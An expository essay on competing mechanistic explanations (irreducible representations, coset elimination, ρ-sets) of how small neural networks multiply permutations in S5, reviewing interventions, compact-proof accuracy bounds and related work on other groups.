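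Their comparison with modular addition has a weakness. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that networks trained on modular addition use approximate cosets, sets that play the role of cosets even when the group has no suitable subgroup. If that is right, the networks in the last column may be doing something related to coset elimination, which would make their similar results less surprising. But the algebra above does not depend on the comparison. On S5, the representation and coset accounts predict the same result in each sign and absolute-value test.

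The tests were still worth running, because if flipping both signs had ruined the networks, that would have counted against both accounts. But the tests cannot show whether the networks use cosets or matrices. On that question, the concentration measure from the previous section is still stronger evidence than any row in the table.

### Tests aimed at the disagreement

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, ran a more specific kind of test on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a running state. The networks had to track the running product of permutations in A5, the group of the 60 even orderings of five objects. Partway through training, six networks could identify which of 20 three-member cosets the product was in, but not which member it was.

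Zhang and Li found directions in the networks' internal state that distinguished the cosets, three in four of the networks and seven in the other two. They replaced the components along those directions with the corresponding ones from another sequence, the donor, and let the run continue. Over the next 50 positions, between 90.0% and 99.9% of predictions followed the donor's coset. When they replaced everything except those components, between 89.1% and 99.9% still followed the original coset. The networks and the task are different, so this doesn't settle how the one-layer networks multiply. But it is an example of a targeted test, because the researchers changed one proposed variable, predicted the particular answer that should follow, and used the rest of the state as a control.

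The coset account allows a similar test on S5. In a network that relies on the 25 cosets that each fix one object in one place, a researcher could silence the neurons for "5 is in first place" and "3 is in second place", along with the few neurons that track parity. If the network works by elimination, it should no longer distinguish an ordering that begins 3 5 from the same ordering with those two objects exchanged. For example, when the product is 3 5 1 2 4, the candidate 5 3 1 2 4 would no longer receive any penalty.

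Every other wrong candidate would still receive at least one penalty. Errors should therefore appear only for the six products that begin 3 5, which account for 720 of the 14,400 input pairs. Each wrong answer should be the exchanged ordering. If the neurons were instead carrying out parts of a matrix multiplication, there would be no obvious reason for the errors to stay within those six products.

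The same approach can be used for other circuits:

1. Write down the rival mechanisms in enough detail to work through an example by hand. For a ReLU network, this includes what the ReLU does at each step.
2. For each possible intervention, work out what every rival predicts. Set aside the ones on which they agree, or use them only as checks that could rule out all the rivals together.
3. Carry out an intervention on which they disagree, and predict the particular errors as well as the overall accuracy. Make a change of similar size elsewhere in the network as a control.
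4. Report every test, including those that failed or gave unclear results. In the published ablations, two of the 128 networks did not keep their accuracy, and those two are a good place to look for a mechanism that the coset account misses.

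## How the paper was received and how its explanation fared

Stander and colleagues presented their paper as a poster at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. In the abstract, they bluntly describe the earlier paper as one that "alleges to find a different algorithm for this same problem". The two teams still seem to have been on good terms. In the acknowledgements, Stander and colleagues thank Bilal Chughtai for helpful discussions throughout the project, and Neel Nanda for telling them not to hold back for fear of offending him. A web search found no public reviews of the paper and no published reply from Chughtai, Chan or Nanda.

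The paper's two versions describe the earlier evidence differently. In December 2023 the team wrote that it had reproduced almost all of the earlier results. In the published version it wrote that cosets also explain most of the evidence, and that it could not replicate the rest. "The rest" appears to mean the claims that the network stores and multiplies matrices, so this is probably a change of wording rather than a new finding.

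### What the coset account left open

Wu and colleagues tested the coset account most fully, in a paper published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. They trained 100 networks of the same design on S5 and confirmed both teams' observations that single neurons concentrate on irreps and on cosets. But they concluded that neither team had explained how the neurons combine to produce an answer, which was much the same criticism Stander's team had made of Chughtai's.

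They list three things that the coset account leaves unspecified:

1. **The values of L and R.** The sum L(a) + R(b) has to be zero when the product is in the neuron's coset, and many choices of values achieve that. Some of them would also bring the sum close to zero for many other pairs, and the network would then perform badly.
2. **The output weights.** They have to be lower for candidates in the coset than for the others, which still leaves a great deal of freedom.
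3. **The biases.** These are constants that the network adds to the candidates' scores. The coset account doesn't mention them, and Wu and colleagues found that they were large.

They also worked out extra conditions under which elimination guarantees perfect accuracy. For example, each neuron's output weight must be the same for every candidate outside its coset, and the biases must be zero. Stander and colleagues had not checked whether their networks met such conditions. The networks that Wu and colleagues trained did not come close to meeting them.

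### Vectors that an irrep permutes

Wu and colleagues instead propose an explanation that starts from a geometric fact. Giving each of the five objects its own axis in five-dimensional space, then removing the direction in which all five coordinates are equal, turns the axes into five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The matrices of the standard irrep permute these vectors just as the permutations move the objects. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors that an irrep ρ permutes in this way a ρ-set. Most vectors in the space belong only to ρ-sets with at least 120 members, so a set of five is unusual.

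Small ρ-sets connect irreps to cosets. The permutations that leave one of the five vectors unchanged are those that keep one object in place, and they form a copy of S4. The permutations that carry this vector to a given other member of the set form a coset of that S4. So if a neuron's value depends only on where ρ sends the vector, it is built from a single irrep and constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any function on the group with both properties must come from a ρ-set.

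For one embedding of one neuron, then, ρ-sets add nothing to what the two earlier teams had observed between them. The new claims concern how a neuron's weights fit together and how the neurons fit with one another. Let u and v be two vectors from the ρ-set and w a fixed vector. Up to scaling, each neuron has the form:

L(a) = u · ρ(a)w

R(b) = −w · ρ(b)v

output weight for candidate c = −u · ρ(c)v

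The network has a neuron, or several that together function as one, for every pair (u, v), and all of these neurons use the same w.

For the standard irrep, the neuron in the earlier table already has this form. It tests whether the product begins with 5, using the values 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. In the ρ-set explanation, it is one of 25 such neurons, one for each object in each place, and all of them use the same five values. The neuron for a given object and place gets L from the entry in that place of a, and R from the object's position in b.

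With shared numbers, the network does not need the sign-reversed copies that Stander and colleagues used to explain how it catches the products a single neuron misses. Suppose both inputs are the identity, so the right answer is 1 2 3 4 5, and consider the candidate 2 1 3 4 5. The neuron for "object 2 is in first place" has a sum of 2 − 1 = 1, so it fires and penalises the candidate. The neuron for "object 1 is in second place" has a sum of 1 − 2 = −1, so it does not fire. The single penalty is enough to put the candidate behind the right answer.

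This works for every wrong candidate. Five neurons, one for each place, can penalise it. Their sums add up to zero because each of the five numbers appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the candidate is wrong, some of the sums are not zero, so at least one must be positive and its neuron fires. For the right answer, all five sums are zero. Wu and colleagues prove a more general version, which covers the standard irrep and any choice of w.

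So the neurons in this circuit do rule out cosets, as Stander and colleagues had said. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same work, depicts the coset account as a sieve and its own as a set of planes separating the right answer from the wrong ones. Both pictures describe the same weights for the standard irrep, but for larger ρ-sets the output weights can take more than two values, so "each neuron rules out one coset" is a simplification. The preprint's abstract describes an explanation that "unifies" the earlier ones; in the conference version this became "a step towards unifying" them.

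The formula also predicts the correlations between the output weights of different neurons. For the standard irrep, the correlation should be 100% for neurons that test the same coset and should average about −4% for neurons that test different cosets (−25% if they share an object or a place, and about 6% if they share neither). In their published version, Stander and colleagues replaced their earlier figures with averages of 81.4% for neurons on the same coset and −0.2% for neurons that share only a family of conjugate subgroups. These figures match the predictions only roughly, but they are averages over many subgroups.

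Another piece of evidence is how often networks learn each irrep. S5 has two irreps of size 4, the standard one and the same matrices multiplied by the permutation's sign, and Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn the standard one much more often. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the standard irrep and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons in the first case and 100 in the second. Wu and colleagues report that networks learn irreps with smaller ρ-sets more often, whatever the size of the matrices, and that this rule orders all the irreps correctly. The frequencies were already known when they proposed the rule, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

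### The compact-proof test

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a compact proof, a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy that takes less time to compute than trying every input. They took the method from earlier work that one of them, Jason Gross, had led. A program receives the network's weights and a description of the proposed mechanism, which in this case labels each neuron with its irrep and its ρ-set. The bound must hold even if the description is wrong, so a bad explanation can only lower it. The program works in four steps:

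1. It builds an idealised network whose weights follow the explanation exactly.
2. It finds the smallest lead that the right answer has over any wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates the most that the differences between the real and idealised weights could take away from this lead.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss. The real network must answer these correctly, and their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

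For instance, if the right answer leads by 5 in the idealised network and the differences in the weights can reduce that lead by at most 3, the right answer must still lead by at least 2 in the real network. The program never has to calculate all 120 scores for that pair.

The explanation makes the program fast. In an idealised ρ-set network, a candidate's score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer. Changing the inputs only rearranges the scores among the candidates, so the right answer's lead is the same for all 14,400 pairs and the program needs to check only one. Brute force's work grows with the cube of the group's size, while the program's grows with the square. On S5 the program took 0.75 seconds on average and brute force took 2.20, so the program was about three times as fast. That comparison leaves out the time spent finding the labels. Wu and colleagues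 ran the search several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound, which is legitimate because the bound holds whichever labels they use.

The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. Wu and colleagues also replaced the real weights with the idealised ones. In every network that fitted the explanation, replacing all the weights lowered the loss, which suggests that the parts of the weights the explanation leaves out were mostly noise.

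Wu and colleagues wrote a second program for the coset account. It averages each neuron's values over its cosets and assumes the worst about anything the account doesn't specify. They ran it on networks they had trained without biases, because biases would have made a good bound harder to get. The lower bound on accuracy was still 0% for every network. The idealised coset networks scored the right answer highest, but the possible errors were larger than its lead over the other answers.

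A bound of 0% is weak evidence that the coset account is false. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too strict, and that turning an informal explanation into a program involves judgement. The result still suggests that the published account is too loose to guarantee much about a network's behaviour.

In the abstract they write that they could not get a useful bound from previous explanations, but they describe no separate program for the representation account. Such a program would have been hard to write, because that account doesn't specify how the ReLU neurons multiply, and the idealised network needs definite weights.

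Even a good bound does not show which description of a mechanism is best. The proof is about a formula for the weights, so anyone who reached the same formula in another way would get the same bound. Stander and colleagues' account would have given an equally good bound for the standard irrep if they had added that the neurons share their five numbers and cover all 25 cosets evenly.

### The networks without a good bound

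The other 55 networks were also accurate, as brute force gave an average accuracy of 100% across the whole set. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 did not fit the ρ-set explanation. Their averages imply that the program gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for each of these. About ten others fit the explanation, but not closely enough for a bound of 95%.

Wu and colleagues identified two kinds of misfit. In some networks, the neurons do not all use the same w. These networks had higher loss and larger weights, so training had probably settled on a worse solution. In others, some pairs (u, v) have no neuron. They speculate that such a network approximates the full sum from the neurons it has, as one can estimate an integral from a sample of points. Misfits were also common on other groups. They made up 48% of networks on S4 and 78% on A5, the group of even orderings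 of five objects.

All 100 S5 networks, including the 45 that did not fit, showed both of the original patterns, with neurons that concentrate on single irreps and on cosets. A network can therefore show these patterns and multiply permutations almost perfectly without anyone fully understanding how it does so. This counts against Stander and colleagues' claim to have "completely" reverse-engineered their networks. They identified coset circuits by measuring concentration, which does not show whether the neurons combine in an unexpected way.

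The share of misfits could be different in the coset paper's 128 networks, because Wu and colleagues used another version of the training algorithm and many fewer passes through the data. They noticed no significant difference in the trained networks, though. They say they discovered the misfits when they tried and failed to get good bounds. The interventions in the coset paper had not revealed a similar gap, perhaps because its table reports averages over all the networks.

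### Later work on other groups

Other researchers have since found coset structure outside the permutation groups. In *The Representations of Deep Neural Networks Trained on Dihedral Group Multiplication*, McCracken, Wei and colleagues studied dihedral groups, which consist of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon. They report that neurons concentrate on cosets and approximate cosets, and that circuits of both kinds play a key role in how the networks learn the task. This is consistent with earlier reports of approximate cosets in modular addition. The findings make it less likely that what Stander and colleagues found is peculiar to S5 and S6, but the concentration is evidence about single neurons and doesn't show how they combine.

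*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, by He, Wang and colleagues, proves that when a two-layer network learns group composition, an idealised form of training climbs an energy function defined in terms of the group's representations. Such results could help explain why each neuron settles on a single irrep, which the coset account has never explained well.

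Brook Stefanou's experiment, which Stefanou describes as a first project in the field, seems at first to count against the coset account. On a project page titled *Mechanistic interpretability*, Stefanou argues that the published evidence cannot distinguish between the two accounts because it relies on characters. The experiment therefore compares two groups of 104 elements, one dihedral and one dicyclic, that have the same character table but different subgroups.

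Stefanou trained small transformers on both groups, then trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict from a network's internal state which coset contained the product. As a control, a second classifier made the same prediction using only the irreps on which the network concentrated. Over 27 matched pairs of runs, the probe did about five percentage points worse than the control on average for each group. A larger set of 105 pairs gave the same overall result. Stefanou concluded that cosets add nothing beyond the irreps in use.

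The probes covered only normal subgroups, those whose left and right cosets coincide. In S5, the coset account uses a normal subgroup, the even permutations, only to track parity. Otherwise it relies on subgroups such as S4 and F20, which are not normal. The dihedral group in the experiment has 52 non-normal subgroups of order two, one for each reflection, which the probes did not test.

The control is a more serious problem. In S5, a classifier given the entries of the standard matrices could answer all 25 questions about which object is in which place. The probe would then have no advantage over the control, even in a network that worked entirely by ruling out cosets. Both accounts predict Stefanou's result, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.
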